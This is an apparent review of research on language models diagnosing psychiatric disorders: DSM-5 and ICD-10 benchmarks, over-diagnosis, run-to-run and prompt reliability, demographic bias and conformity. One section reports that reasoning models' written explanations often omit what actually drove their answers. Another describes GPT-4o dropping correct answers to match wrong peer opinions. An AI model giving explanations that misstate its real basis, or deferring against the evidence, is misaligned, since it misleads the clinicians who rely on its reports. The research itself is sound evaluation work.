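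Researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale built a system around Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process sound and images as well as text, and tested it on video recordings of actors portraying schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder. The system and teams of psychiatrists rated ten aspects of mental state, including mood, speech, delusions and suicidal thoughts. The system's overall assessment came close to the psychiatrists', according to Geekweek Interia's *Psychiatra czy sztuczna inteligencja?* (2026), a Polish news article that gives no scores. Its errors included misjudging the patient's appearance and subtler movements, which video should capture better than a transcript.

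Both transcripts and recordings also include someone else's questions. In the AMDP study, trained psychiatrists conducted the interviews and decided what to follow up, so the models only had to interpret the answers. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires models to interview a virtual patient, examine their mental state, make a diagnosis and plan treatment, in a simulation based on 1,193 hospital records and covering 76 ICD-11 disorders. The best model scored 37 percentage points below clinicians on the researchers' measure of objective psychiatric competence, and assessing the patient's mental state was one of the main weaknesses.

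## Can models apply diagnostic rules when disorders share symptoms?

Language models usually recognise a disorder when the case describes it in full. They do much worse when the symptoms fit two disorders and only a single fact, such as a past manic episode, distinguishes them. They also tend to give more diagnoses than necessary. Most of the evidence comes from DSM-5 cases, so it is weaker evidence of how models apply ICD-10 rules than of how they apply diagnostic rules in general.

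To diagnose Marta, a clinician finds her symptoms, counts them and checks how long they have lasted. The clinician then lists the disorders that could explain them, rules out those that don't fit the facts, and decides how many diagnoses to give Marta. A model's accuracy score doesn't show which of these steps went wrong.

Sun and colleagues reviewed errors on MentalDx Bench, the ICD-11 test with 76 disorders. Most commonly, the model identified the symptoms correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. The second most common error was listing several possible disorders without picking the right one, and the third was overlooking symptoms. This rough evidence suggests that choosing among possible disorders caused at least as much trouble as finding the symptoms. To study that choice directly, researchers need cases in which they control which facts are present.

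### Cases built from the rules

*MentalBench* (2026) provides 24,750 such cases. It first turned the text of DSM-5 into a graph that links 23 disorders to 84 symptoms. The graph records which symptoms each disorder requires, how many must be present and how long they must last. It also has 87 entries for disorders that are easily confused, each stating when the confusion arises and which fact tells the disorders apart. A psychiatrist checked the graph against DSM-5.

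The researchers drew patient profiles from the graph and had three language models write them up as four kinds of case:

- A complete chart is a formal summary that meets every DSM-5 requirement for one disorder.
- A patient narrative describes one disorder in the patient's own everyday words and leaves some of the evidence out.
- An ambiguous case fits two disorders and omits the fact that would separate them, so the correct answer is both.
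- A resolvable case also has overlapping symptoms but includes the deciding fact, so the correct answer is one disorder.

Suppose a patient has major depression and hears voices. Under DSM-5, the diagnosis is schizoaffective disorder if the voices have persisted for at least two weeks without the depression, and major depression with psychotic features if they haven't. If the case description omits this detail, both diagnoses remain possible.

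Every case came with four options. Models were asked to choose one for the charts and narratives, and one or more for the ambiguous and resolvable cases. On the ambiguous and resolvable cases, a model scored only if it chose exactly the right set.

| Model | Complete chart | Patient narrative | Ambiguous | Resolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% |
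| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 81% | 40% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94% | 83% | 53% | 18% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 90% | 78% | 55% | 3% |

The six models scored similarly on complete charts but differed sharply in the last two columns. The closed models (GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini), which users can reach only through the developer's service, tended to pick one disorder even when the case left two open. The three open models, which anyone can download, tended to keep both disorders even when the case ruled one out.

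Either habit produces a good score on one kind of case and a bad score on the other. A reader who recognised the two overlapping disorders and always named both would get every ambiguous case right and every resolvable case wrong, for an average of 50%. No model in the test did that well. The seven closed models each averaged between 43% and 47% across the two kinds of case, although their scores on the ambiguous cases ranged from 9% to 40%. The closed models therefore differed more in how readily they settled on one answer than in how well they distinguished resolvable cases from ambiguous ones.

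This is hard to see in the overall scores because more than half of the cases are resolvable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 63%, partly because it tends to give single answers, which suits this mix of cases.

Some errors in resolvable cases suggest which rules models fail to apply. Models often confused major depression with adjustment disorder or bipolar disorder, and mixed up schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, and bipolar disorder with psychosis. They also had trouble recognising persistent depressive disorder, which differs from major depression mainly in how long it lasts. The researchers take this as a failure to apply the duration rule. Models also misread the course of the illness in PsychBench, which used ICD-10.

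### Is one answer wrong when two remain?

Whether GPT-5.1 failed the ambiguous cases depends partly on how one reads the prompt. Under DSM-5, a patient can't have both bipolar disorder and major depressive disorder, so a model that took the prompt to mean which disorders the patient has would be right to choose one. The researchers wanted the disorders the patient might have. They describe a missing second answer as a missed comorbidity (an additional disorder), but in these cases it is an alternative diagnosis. In their Seoul study, Bang and colleagues counted it as a mistake when GPT-4 combined diagnoses that exclude each other.

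A psychiatrist with an ambiguous case would ask the patient another question, which *MentalBench* did not allow. But models also settled on a diagnosis too early in the sequential test by Presacan and colleagues, where they could ask for more information. The wording of the *MentalBench* prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The researchers also tested three prompts on the resolvable cases, telling the models to choose all applicable diagnoses, one or more, or only one. All the models did well when told to choose only one, and much worse under the other two instructions. The open models therefore seem able to identify the disorder that fits best, but not to rule out the second-best one.

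That is an encouraging sign of their knowledge of DSM-5, but the single-answer prompt makes the task easier by stating that only one option is correct, which the exclusion rule was supposed to establish. A clinician doesn't know this in advance, and some patients need several diagnoses. A model always prompted for one answer would miss the alcohol dependence of a patient who also has depression, and it couldn't correctly answer any ambiguous case in *MentalBench*.

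### Do synthetic cases only test the graph?

The graph produced both the cases and the correct answers, so a model can lose marks for a reasonable interpretation of DSM-5 that differs from the one built into the graph. The cases also contain only what the graph can represent, whereas a real patient may contradict an earlier answer or describe a symptom that fits no category.

The 24,750 cases are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from only 1,650 profiles. The researchers turned each profile into 15 texts, using five invented patients and three writing models. Two experts rated 220 of the cases on a five-point scale. Their average ratings for diagnostic validity were 4.7 and 4.4 overall, but only 4.2 and 4.0 for the ambiguous cases, where the closed models scored worst.

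On the other hand, researchers can be sure whether the deciding fact is present only if the case is artificial. In a hospital record, nobody can be sure whether a model missed a clue or the psychiatrist forgot to write it down. The artificial cases are also new, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The contrast between ambiguous and resolvable cases is the most convincing result, because both kinds come from the same graph and share most of its faults. The exact percentages are less trustworthy as estimates of how models would do in a clinic.

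None of the cases properly tests whether a model can count symptoms against a diagnostic threshold. The complete charts always have enough symptoms. According to the researchers, the profiles behind the patient narratives fall below the DSM-5 thresholds, yet the correct answer is always a disorder, so someone who applied the criteria strictly would have to reject all four options. GPT-5.1's score of 90% on these narratives therefore shows that it can recognise a disorder from partial evidence, which is useful but is a different skill from applying the criteria. Testing that skill would need cases that fall one symptom short, with "no disorder" among the options.

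### What carries over to ICD-10

The kinds of error models make under DSM-5 probably carry over to ICD-10 better than their scores do. Settling on one disorder too early, or keeping a diagnosis that the facts of the case rule out, would cause errors under any set of rules. The choice between a depressive episode (F32) and bipolar disorder (F31) also works much as it does in DSM-5, because both systems base it on whether the patient has had a manic episode.

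DSM-5 and ICD-10 have different duration requirements for schizophrenia and different rules for separating psychosis from mood disorders. A model that applied the DSM-5 rules perfectly would therefore get some ICD-10 cases wrong, and *MentalBench* can't show whether a model confuses the two systems. A multiple-choice test also has no equivalent of ICD-10's provisional diagnosis.

### Candidates during an interview

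*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test of newer models in conversation, using the *MentalBench* graph to create 345 simulated patients, each with one disorder. A model playing the doctor began with "What brings you in today?" and could ask questions for up to 20 turns. The simulated patient revealed a symptom only when asked about it. After each answer, the model listed its possible diagnoses, and the researchers compared them with the disorders still consistent with the evidence.

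Claude Sonnet 5's final diagnosis was correct for 76% of the patients when GPT-5.6 Terra played them. On average, it listed only 59% of the disorders that were still possible, and 72% of the disorders it listed were possible. GPT-5.4 listed more of the possible disorders (65%) but also more that did not fit the evidence. It took an average of 15 turns, compared with Claude's eight, and reached a similar accuracy of 74%. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, diagnosed fewer than half of the patients correctly.

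The models also stopped before they had collected all the evidence that their own diagnoses required under DSM-5. Claude had collected 69% of it, and GPT-5.4 had collected 73%. Like the closed models in *MentalBench*, Claude narrowed the possible diagnoses early and was usually right. The simulation may favor this approach because every patient had exactly one disorder. The scoring of the lists is also approximate, since it correlated only moderately (0.43) with ratings by two psychiatrists, who did not fully agree with each other.

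### Too many diagnoses

When models diagnose textbook cases without a list of options, their most common error is over-diagnosis, or giving disorders that the reference diagnoses don't include. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) gave four models 106 vignettes from a DSM-5-TR casebook. The casebook lists 163 diagnoses, about 1.5 per patient. When asked directly, the models each gave between 183 and 257.

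The researchers then added a check that can only remove diagnoses. Suppose a model has listed major depression, adjustment disorder and generalised anxiety disorder. In a new prompt, they ask whether the patient needs both of the first two diagnoses or whether one explains the other better. If the model keeps only major depression, the next prompt pairs it with generalised anxiety disorder. The process ends when the model has judged every remaining pair or only one diagnosis is left.

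The last two columns below show how many diagnoses the check removed, calculated from the published totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro are reasoning models.

| Model | Sensitivity, before → after | Positive predictive value, before → after | Wrong diagnoses removed | Right diagnoses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.63 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 36 | 5 |
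| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.67 | 19 | 6 |
| o3-pro | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 8 | 9 |

The check and the use of a reasoning model each significantly improved positive predictive value, and neither significantly changed sensitivity. The counts suggest that o3-pro performed slightly better without the check, although Sarma and colleagues conclude that o3-pro with the check performed best overall. For o3-pro, the check removed nine correct diagnoses and eight incorrect ones, and the F1 score across all diagnoses fell from 0.78 to 0.77. It rose for the other three models. The check was most useful for models that over-diagnosed heavily, and o3-pro had already removed most of the excess diagnoses without it.

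The reasoning models' advantage may not come from reasoning alone, because o3-pro and GPT-4.1 also differ in other ways. It is also unclear what the check tested. The prompt printed in the paper includes the names of the two disorders but not the vignette, and the researchers sent each prompt without earlier context. If the models received nothing else, they were using general knowledge about which disorders tend to explain others, not facts about the patient. That knowledge could be enough to drop adjustment disorder in favour of major depression, but not to determine whether Marta had ever been manic.

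One vignette described a person with no disorder, and every model gave that person at least one diagnosis. A single case is weak evidence, but counting symptoms strictly should have prevented this mistake. The prompt may have encouraged it by describing the patient as having "one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses".

### Had the models seen the casebook?

Models may have learned published cases during training, so Sarma and colleagues tested whether they could reproduce them. The researchers cut off each vignette at two points, after the third sentence and halfway through, and each time asked the models for the exact next two or three sentences. No model reproduced any sentence. The continuations also shared few word sequences with the originals. Average scores were between 0.11 and 0.15 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and about 0.01 on BLEU-4, which measures matching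 runs of up to four words.

This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but a model can learn a case's diagnosis in training without learning to reproduce the text. The researchers accept that some exposure in training is possible, but argue that comparisons between methods would still be informative.

Popular casebooks are hard to keep out of training data, especially as researchers reuse them. For example, Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2025) built the 5,188 test items in *PsychiatryBench* from textbooks and casebooks, including *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*. Researchers could still test models on a published case if they changed a decisive fact in it. A model that still gives the published diagnosis has probably memorized the case or is ignoring the changed fact.

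### Letting experts write the steps

In an earlier study, *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), the same group made the models follow rules that experts had written. The researchers turned decision trees from a DSM-5-TR handbook of differential diagnosis into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time. The model's answer to each question determined the next one, and the path through the tree led to the diagnosis.

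*AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on cases from a set of 93 vignettes. Direct prompting gave a sensitivity of about 77% and a positive predictive value of about 40%, or roughly three wrong diagnoses for every two right ones. With decision trees, positive predictive value rose to about 65%, but sensitivity fell to about 71%. One wrong answer near the top of a strict tree can cause a missed diagnosis.

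The models still had to interpret the written rules. At first they confused substance use with the side effects of medical treatment and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them. The researchers had to reword the questions using a separate set of training cases. Karthik Sarma, who led the study, told Dolan that he would expect performance to be "much worse in the real world".

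### Programs that cannot break the rules

Software that applies diagnostic criteria is much older than language models. McGuffin and colleagues developed OPCRIT, the Operational Criteria Checklist, in 1991. A clinician or researcher uses a patient's notes to fill in 90 items on symptoms, personal and family history, and functioning before the illness. The program then applies the criteria of 12 classification systems, as *Schizoaffective Disorder in an acute psychiatric unit* describes. These include ICD-10, and *The health informatics cohort enhancement project (HICE)* used OPCRIT's ICD-10 codes as its "gold standard" for 100 patients.

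OPCRIT always produces the same diagnosis from the same 90 answers, but two people can fill in the checklist differently because they have to judge whether each symptom was present. *Schizoaffective Disorder in an acute psychiatric unit* cites a kappa of 0.73 for OPCRIT, and *Integrating biological pathway polygenic scores and trauma in psychosis*, a recent multi-site study, reports 0.7. Some disagreement therefore remains even when a program applies the rules without error. Similarly, a language model that followed the ICD-10 criteria perfectly could still give the wrong diagnosis if it misread the symptoms.

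OPCRIT is also time-consuming and includes diagnoses no longer in use, according to Richard, Pignon and colleagues (2018) in *ODIP (OUTIL DE DIAGNOSTIC INFORMATISé DES PSYCHOSES / PSYCHOSIS COMPUTERIZED DIAGNOSTIC TOOL)*. They replaced its 90 items with 13 that distinguish between the psychotic disorders of DSM-IV, the predecessor of DSM-5.

A language model could do the slow work of reading the notes and extracting the symptoms, and a program could then apply the rules. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes a system that divides the work roughly this way. GPT-3.5 lists the symptoms in a case. Software converts each symptom into numbers that represent its meaning and finds the 10 to 30 closest entries in a database taken from DSM-5-TR. GPT-3.5 then discards false matches, such as symptoms that the patient denied,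 and the program ranks the disorders linked to the remaining matches.

On 35 questions from medical and psychology licensing exams, CapyEngine ranked the correct diagnosis first 49% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 57% for a group of three clinicians. With so few questions, none of these differences was clearly significant. When the correct diagnosis only had to appear in the top ten, GPT-4o scored 100%, the clinicians 83% and CapyEngine 63%. GPT-4o could evidently produce the right diagnosis but often did not rank it first. It may have seen the exam questions in training.

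The comparison can't show whether the hybrid design helps, because CapyEngine used an older language model than its rival. Wang and Jiang acknowledge this and suggest testing GPT-3.5 without the database. CapyEngine also matches symptoms without checking their duration, the patient's substance use or other DSM-5 requirements. It therefore leaves out the exclusion rules, for which a program would be most useful. Fouda and colleagues mention a more ambitious design, in which a language model translates the ICD-11 manual into a logic program that experts can inspect.

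### Does the written reasoning show how the model decided?

The intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes may not show whether it applied the diagnostic rules. They often read like a psychiatrist's differential diagnosis, but they may leave out what determined the answer. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, in which researchers put direct hints in the prompts. The models' written reasoning often failed to mention the hints.

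That test did not concern psychiatry, but the same risk applies to hospital notes. A model could choose bipolar disorder because the note mentions lithium, then explain the choice by discussing sleep and elation. The explanation might be clinically sound even if it was not the reason for the diagnosis. Sarma and colleagues did not check the reasoning in their own study, and they warn that it may not have caused the final diagnosis.

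Expert ratings don't solve this problem. Sun and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge several models' written reasoning for logical rigour, evidence and quality of differential diagnosis. Such ratings show whether an argument is convincing, not whether the model used it. The scoring instructions for *MentalHospital*, the simulated clinic by Yang and colleagues, at least limit the credit given for form. They withhold high marks from an answer that merely follows the sequence of symptoms, criteria, differential diagnosis and conclusion, and they cap the score if the model dismisses the alternatives in a single sentence.

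Clinicians' explanations can have the same weakness. *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians’ opinion* compared clinicians' diagnoses before and after they applied the ICD-10 operational criteria and found no significant change. The first impressions may have been right, or the clinicians may have applied the criteria in a way that confirmed them.

Decision trees and OPCRIT have a clear advantage because the recorded answers determine the diagnosis, so a psychiatrist can trace a wrong result to a particular question, such as whether the patient has ever been manic. When a language model answers that question, nobody can see exactly why it produced that answer, but a psychiatrist can check it against the notes.

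When a model makes a diagnosis in a single step, researchers can test its explanation by editing the case description. If the model attributes its diagnosis of bipolar disorder to nine days of elation, deleting the elation should change the diagnosis, but deleting a mention of lithium should not.

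## Does the same patient get the same diagnosis each time?

The diagnosis usually stays the same if the case is clear. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten versions of current chatbots vignettes that met every DSM-5 criterion for anorexia nervosa, and the chatbots almost always diagnosed anorexia. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the diagnosis varied with the model and with the patient's stated sex and ethnicity.

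A language model that makes diagnoses is a rater, like a clinician, and researchers can test its reliability by changing one thing while keeping the rest fixed. There are four things to change:

- **The run.** The same model reads Marta's notes twice with the same prompt. Psychologists call this test-retest reliability.
- **The wording.** The prompt asks for the same thing in different words, which tests parallel-forms reliability.
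- **The model.** Another model reads the same notes with the same prompt.
- **An irrelevant detail.** The notes give Marta a different eye colour or ethnicity, but the same symptoms.

### The same prompt, repeated

A setting called temperature controls how freely the model picks among the likely next tokens. Answers can differ between runs even at 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which of two almost equally probable tokens it picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeat testing even at temperature 0. Answers can also change over time because developers update models without notice.

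A model's answer can change often when it assesses the same case again. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro screened 43 home video clips for autism three times at temperature 0. The label changed between runs for 7 clips (16%) with the simplest prompt and for 16 (37%) with one set-up that added worked examples. These figures may overstate the problem for written histories, which are easier to interpret than video.

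Models answer written exam questions more consistently. In *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking took an exam for medical laboratory staff three times, and its chance-corrected agreement between attempts ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 across the four exam papers. Consistency also depends on the model. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored written patient summaries five times. Claude gave the same ratings every time, while the much smaller Mistral 7B often changed its exact rating.

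The best repeat test of full ICD-10 diagnoses comes from Presacan and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.4 five times on their Romanian hospital notes. When the model gave a diagnosis, it matched the psychiatrists' code to the first decimal (such as F32.1) in 40.5% of cases on average, and matched the broad block in 85.8%. These figures typically varied by less than two percentage points between runs.

However, a model's accuracy can stay steady while its diagnoses of individual patients change. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, a model is always right about 50, always wrong about 30, and has an even chance of being right about each of the other 20 in any run. It will score close to 60% every time, but about ten patients will be diagnosed correctly in one of any two runs and incorrectly in the other. Presacan and colleagues did not report how often individual patients' diagnoses changed, and no study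 appears to have done so for full ICD-10 diagnoses by a leading 2026 model.

### 880 ways to rate an interview

The most thorough study of wording and model choice is Lin (2026), *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*. It used 189 research interviews in which adults talked about their lives and mood with an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. Before the interview, each participant completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on how often eight symptoms of depression had bothered them in the past two weeks. Each symptom is scored from 0 to 3, and 30% of the participants had a total of 10 or more, which is a positive screen.

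Lin used 11 open models, with 1 to 21 billion parameters, to estimate the same scores from the transcripts. The prompts had five wordings, including instructions to complete the questionnaire on the participant's behalf, to rate as an experienced psychiatrist, and to count any symptom the participant didn't mention as absent. Lin gave the models either only the participant's words or the whole conversation. The models rated each symptom with digits or letters, or gave a single total. Lin then used two methods to turn the probabilities of the possible answers into a score. Lin counted every combination as a separate rater, for a total of 880.

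The raters disagreed about every participant. Half of them classified one person as depressed even though that person's PHQ-8 score was 5, well below the threshold.

To find out where such differences come from, Lin divided up the variance of the scores. A small invented example shows the principle.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 14 |

The mean of the four scores is 9, and their variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 17. The models' averages are 5 and 13, which have a variance of 16, and the patients' averages are 8 and 10, which have a variance of 1. Model choice therefore explains 16/17 of the variance (94%), and differences between the patients explain the other 6%. If Model 2 had scored the patients 14 and 12 instead, the two models would have ranked the patients' depression in opposite orders, and that 6% would have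 come from the interaction between patient and model.

In Lin's data, model choice explained 30.0% of the variance, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 15.8% arose because the answer format shifted some models' scores more than others'. Even added together, all the components that involve the participant explained only 31%.

These shares depend on which models are included. One of the 11, a one-billion-parameter model that nobody would choose for a clinic, typically flagged 99% of participants. Even when Lin left out each developer's models in turn, though, model choice explained at least 1.9 times as much variance as the participants did.

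### Equal accuracy, different patients

Researchers often summarise a screening tool's performance by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding six points to everyone's score doesn't change it, even though many more people then cross a fixed threshold.

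Two of Lin's models had almost the same AUC in their typical configurations, 0.81 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.80 for Mistral 7B. The table shows their decisions for 100 people like the participants, 30 of whom would screen positive on the questionnaire.

| | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 29 | 51 | 1 |

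AUC would give a clinic no basis for choosing between the two raters, but the choice would determine whether it offered further assessment to 24 people or 80. Among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed on an average of 40% of participants. Among the 75 of these that also reached 70% for both sensitivity and specificity, the average was 12%.

Lin also changed one choice at a time. The first column of figures shows the median share of participants whose result changed at the threshold of 10. The second shows this share when each rater had to flag the same number of people.

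| Change | Threshold of 10 | Same number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall rating instead of a symptom sum | 24% | 15% |
| Unmentioned symptoms rated absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Model told it is a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |

Some of these changes could reasonably lead to a different answer. A rater who assumes that unmentioned symptoms are absent follows a different policy from one who infers them, and clinicians differ in the same way. Reversing the answer letters should make no difference, because the interviews and questions stay the same. Yet when A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of participants flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85.

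### What 40 questionnaires can repair

Much of the disagreement came from some models scoring everyone too high, so Lin tried resetting the thresholds. For example, if a clinic gives the PHQ-8 to 40 of its patients and 12 screen positive, it would set each model's threshold to flag about 12 of those 40, then use that threshold for everyone else. In Lin's data, this cut disagreement between raters on the remaining participants from 40% to 20% and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%.

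The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a rater that flagged nobody would be correct for the 70% of participants who didn't screen positive. Median sensitivity also fell from 83% to 56% after recalibration, so the typical rater missed more of the people who did. A threshold that kept at least 80% of the positive screens among the 40 avoided most of that loss, but disagreement was then 27% and accuracy 68%.

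Changing the threshold cannremove the rest of the disagreement, because the models rank patients differently. If one model ranks four patients A, B, C, D from most to least depressed, another ranks them A, C, B, D, and each flags two, the first will flag A and B and the second A and C. In a service with a fixed number of appointments, changing the model would change some of the patients selected.

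Lin repeated the main analysis on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory. Model choice explained 26.2% of the variance, and differences between participants explained 13.0%. Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of people.

These results don't show whether a leading model gives consistent ICD-10 diagnoses. The PHQ-8 is a self-report questionnaire about depression alone, and a positive screen isn't a diagnosis. The models were small by current standards and had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models ranked participants better, and their configurations agreed more often, but even with the largest, the share of participants flagged varied by tens of percentage points between configurations. Some configurations were unusual, such as those that told the model to answer as if it were the participant. Among 44 conventional ones, disagreement was 31%. No clinicians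 rated the transcripts, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have agreed more often.

### Rewording the case

Rewording can accidentally change the clinical meaning. "Has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" share most of their words, and software that measures similarity may treat them as nearly equivalent. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) therefore used a stricter check on the rewordings they generated for 200 general medical questions. They kept a rewording only if a program classified each version as logically implying the other. A second model then refined the selection, and a clinical expert audited it.

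In tests of 16 open models, extra medical training did not reliably make a model more stable. A model's confidence was only weakly related to whether its answer would change. Psychiatrists' certainty was more informative in one study from before DSM-III, where pairs who both felt certain agreed far more often than pairs in general.

GPT-5.1's average score barely changed with the prompt in the study by Fong and colleagues, but an average can hide changes in individual cases. The wording may matter more when the model gives a number. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to estimate the risk that each of 50 invented patients would need to go to hospital. The researchers started with 15 facts about each patient, including the current diagnosis and depression severity, then added as many as 50 details such as eye colour,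 pet preference and a liking for chocolate. They used four prompts (neutral, logical, focused on human impact, and framed as expert clinical judgement) and repeated each request five times.

GPT-4o mini's risk score drifted further from its starting value as the trivia accumulated, with every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable drift with most prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted with the neutral prompt but not clearly with the logical or human-impact ones. Panda and colleagues also count its drift with the expert prompt as significant, but the p-value of 0.012 is above their corrected threshold of about 0.004. Their summary therefore overstates the results by describing an effect across all models and prompts. Even so, irrelevant details such as a liking for chocolate should not change an estimate of admission risk, and hospital records contain plenty of them.

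### The same symptoms in a different person

McCalla and colleagues built their 1,152 eating disorder vignettes to isolate the effect of the patient's identity. Each vignette first stated the patient's sex, ethnicity, age, income and command of English, and whether they lived in a town. The clinical text that followed was identical within each matched pair. Half of the vignettes described clear anorexia. The others were vaguer and included signs of other problems, such as a stressful event, low motivation and social withdrawal.

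On average, the models diagnosed anorexia in only 24% of the ambiguous vignettes, and they agreed with one another moderately (kappa = 0.41). The odds of a major depressive disorder diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 9.6 times as high for Latin American patients. Asian patients had 2.9 times the odds of an anorexia diagnosis.

Odds ratios sound larger than the changes in probability they represent. If a model diagnosed depression in 20% of White patients, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 6.1 gives odds of about 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The diagnosis would be three times as likely, not six times, but that is still a very large difference for patients with the same symptoms.

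Female patients had less than half the odds of an anorexia diagnosis that male patients had (odds ratio 0.43), although the disorder is more common in women. Differences in prevalence could justify some use of identity in ambiguous cases, but here they would make the diagnosis more likely for female patients. The models may have overcorrected for clinicians' tendency to overlook anorexia in men. The exact ratios may not hold for other cases, since all the ambiguous vignettes describe much the same illness in three writing styles.

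Studies of more typical cases find smaller effects on the diagnosis. Pendse and colleagues (2025) altered 97 DSM-5 training cases to suggest 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o's accuracy was higher for female patients and lower for non-binary ones, but did not differ significantly by ethnicity. The accuracy figures do not reflect that the model often added diagnoses that were not in the reference and diagnosed antisocial behaviour only in patients of colour. Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, gave four models ten cases in which the patient's race was omitted, implied or stated. According to the summary in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), the diagnoses mostly stayed the same, but treatment recommendations often changed for African American patients.

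The result can also depend on how researchers indicate a person's identity. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) had GPT-4o match descriptions of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to a man, a woman or an irrelevant word. When the options used the words "men" and "women", it generally chose women more often. When they used first names such as Travis and Olivia, its choices were closer to an even split or to the proportions in a clinical sample. The researchers suspect that developers' attempts to reduce bias overcorrect when labels are explicit. If so, the explicit descriptions in McCalla's vignettes may produce different effects from the names and pronouns in an ordinary record.

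Any such test also needs a measure of how often answers change when the same question is repeated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a demographic description to general medical questions and found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. If 16% of a model's answers changed on repetition alone, as Gemini's labels did for the autism clips, most of a 20% change would be noise. But noise would not explain why the models in the eating disorder study consistently favoured one group.

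There is less evidence on whether the language a case is written in affects the diagnosis. Lin cites work by Xu and Hu (2026) in which models judged severity differently in different languages. This matters because clinicians use ICD-10 in dozens of languages, and because some studies, such as the Romanian one, translate the notes into English first.

### Giving way to colleagues

Psychiatrists seldom diagnose without knowing what earlier clinicians thought. *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* tested how GPT-4o responds to such opinions. It adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. In September 2024, the model chose among three options in each of three tasks, which were matching circles by size, identifying a brain tumour on a scan, and deciding whether a child's drawing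 of a house suggested depression, ADHD or typical development. In some trials, the prompts first gave the answers of other participants, doctors or psychiatrists.

| Correct answers out of 10 | No opinions | Right and wrong opinions | Five wrong opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Brain tumour | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Child's drawing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring to five psychiatrists can be reasonable, because a drawing is weak evidence of a child's mental state and the "correct" answer was itself an expert consensus. But the model also abandoned the right answer when some of the psychiatrists supported it, and it gave way half the time on the circles, where the answer was visible.

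The experiment used only ten trials per condition, an old model and a task far removed from ICD-10 diagnosis, so it can't show how often this would happen in a clinic. A more useful experiment would give current models a full case history that includes a wrong earlier diagnosis. If the models adopted that diagnosis, they would be least useful as a second opinion when the first was wrong.

### Consistently wrong

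Running a model repeatedly on the same notes reveals only errors that vary between runs. Suppose Marta's notes mention her nine days of elation, but the model fails to use them in any of 100 runs and returns "moderate depressive episode" (F32.1) each time. Its test-retest reliability is perfect, but every answer is wrong, because ICD-10 requires a diagnosis of bipolar disorder (F31.3).

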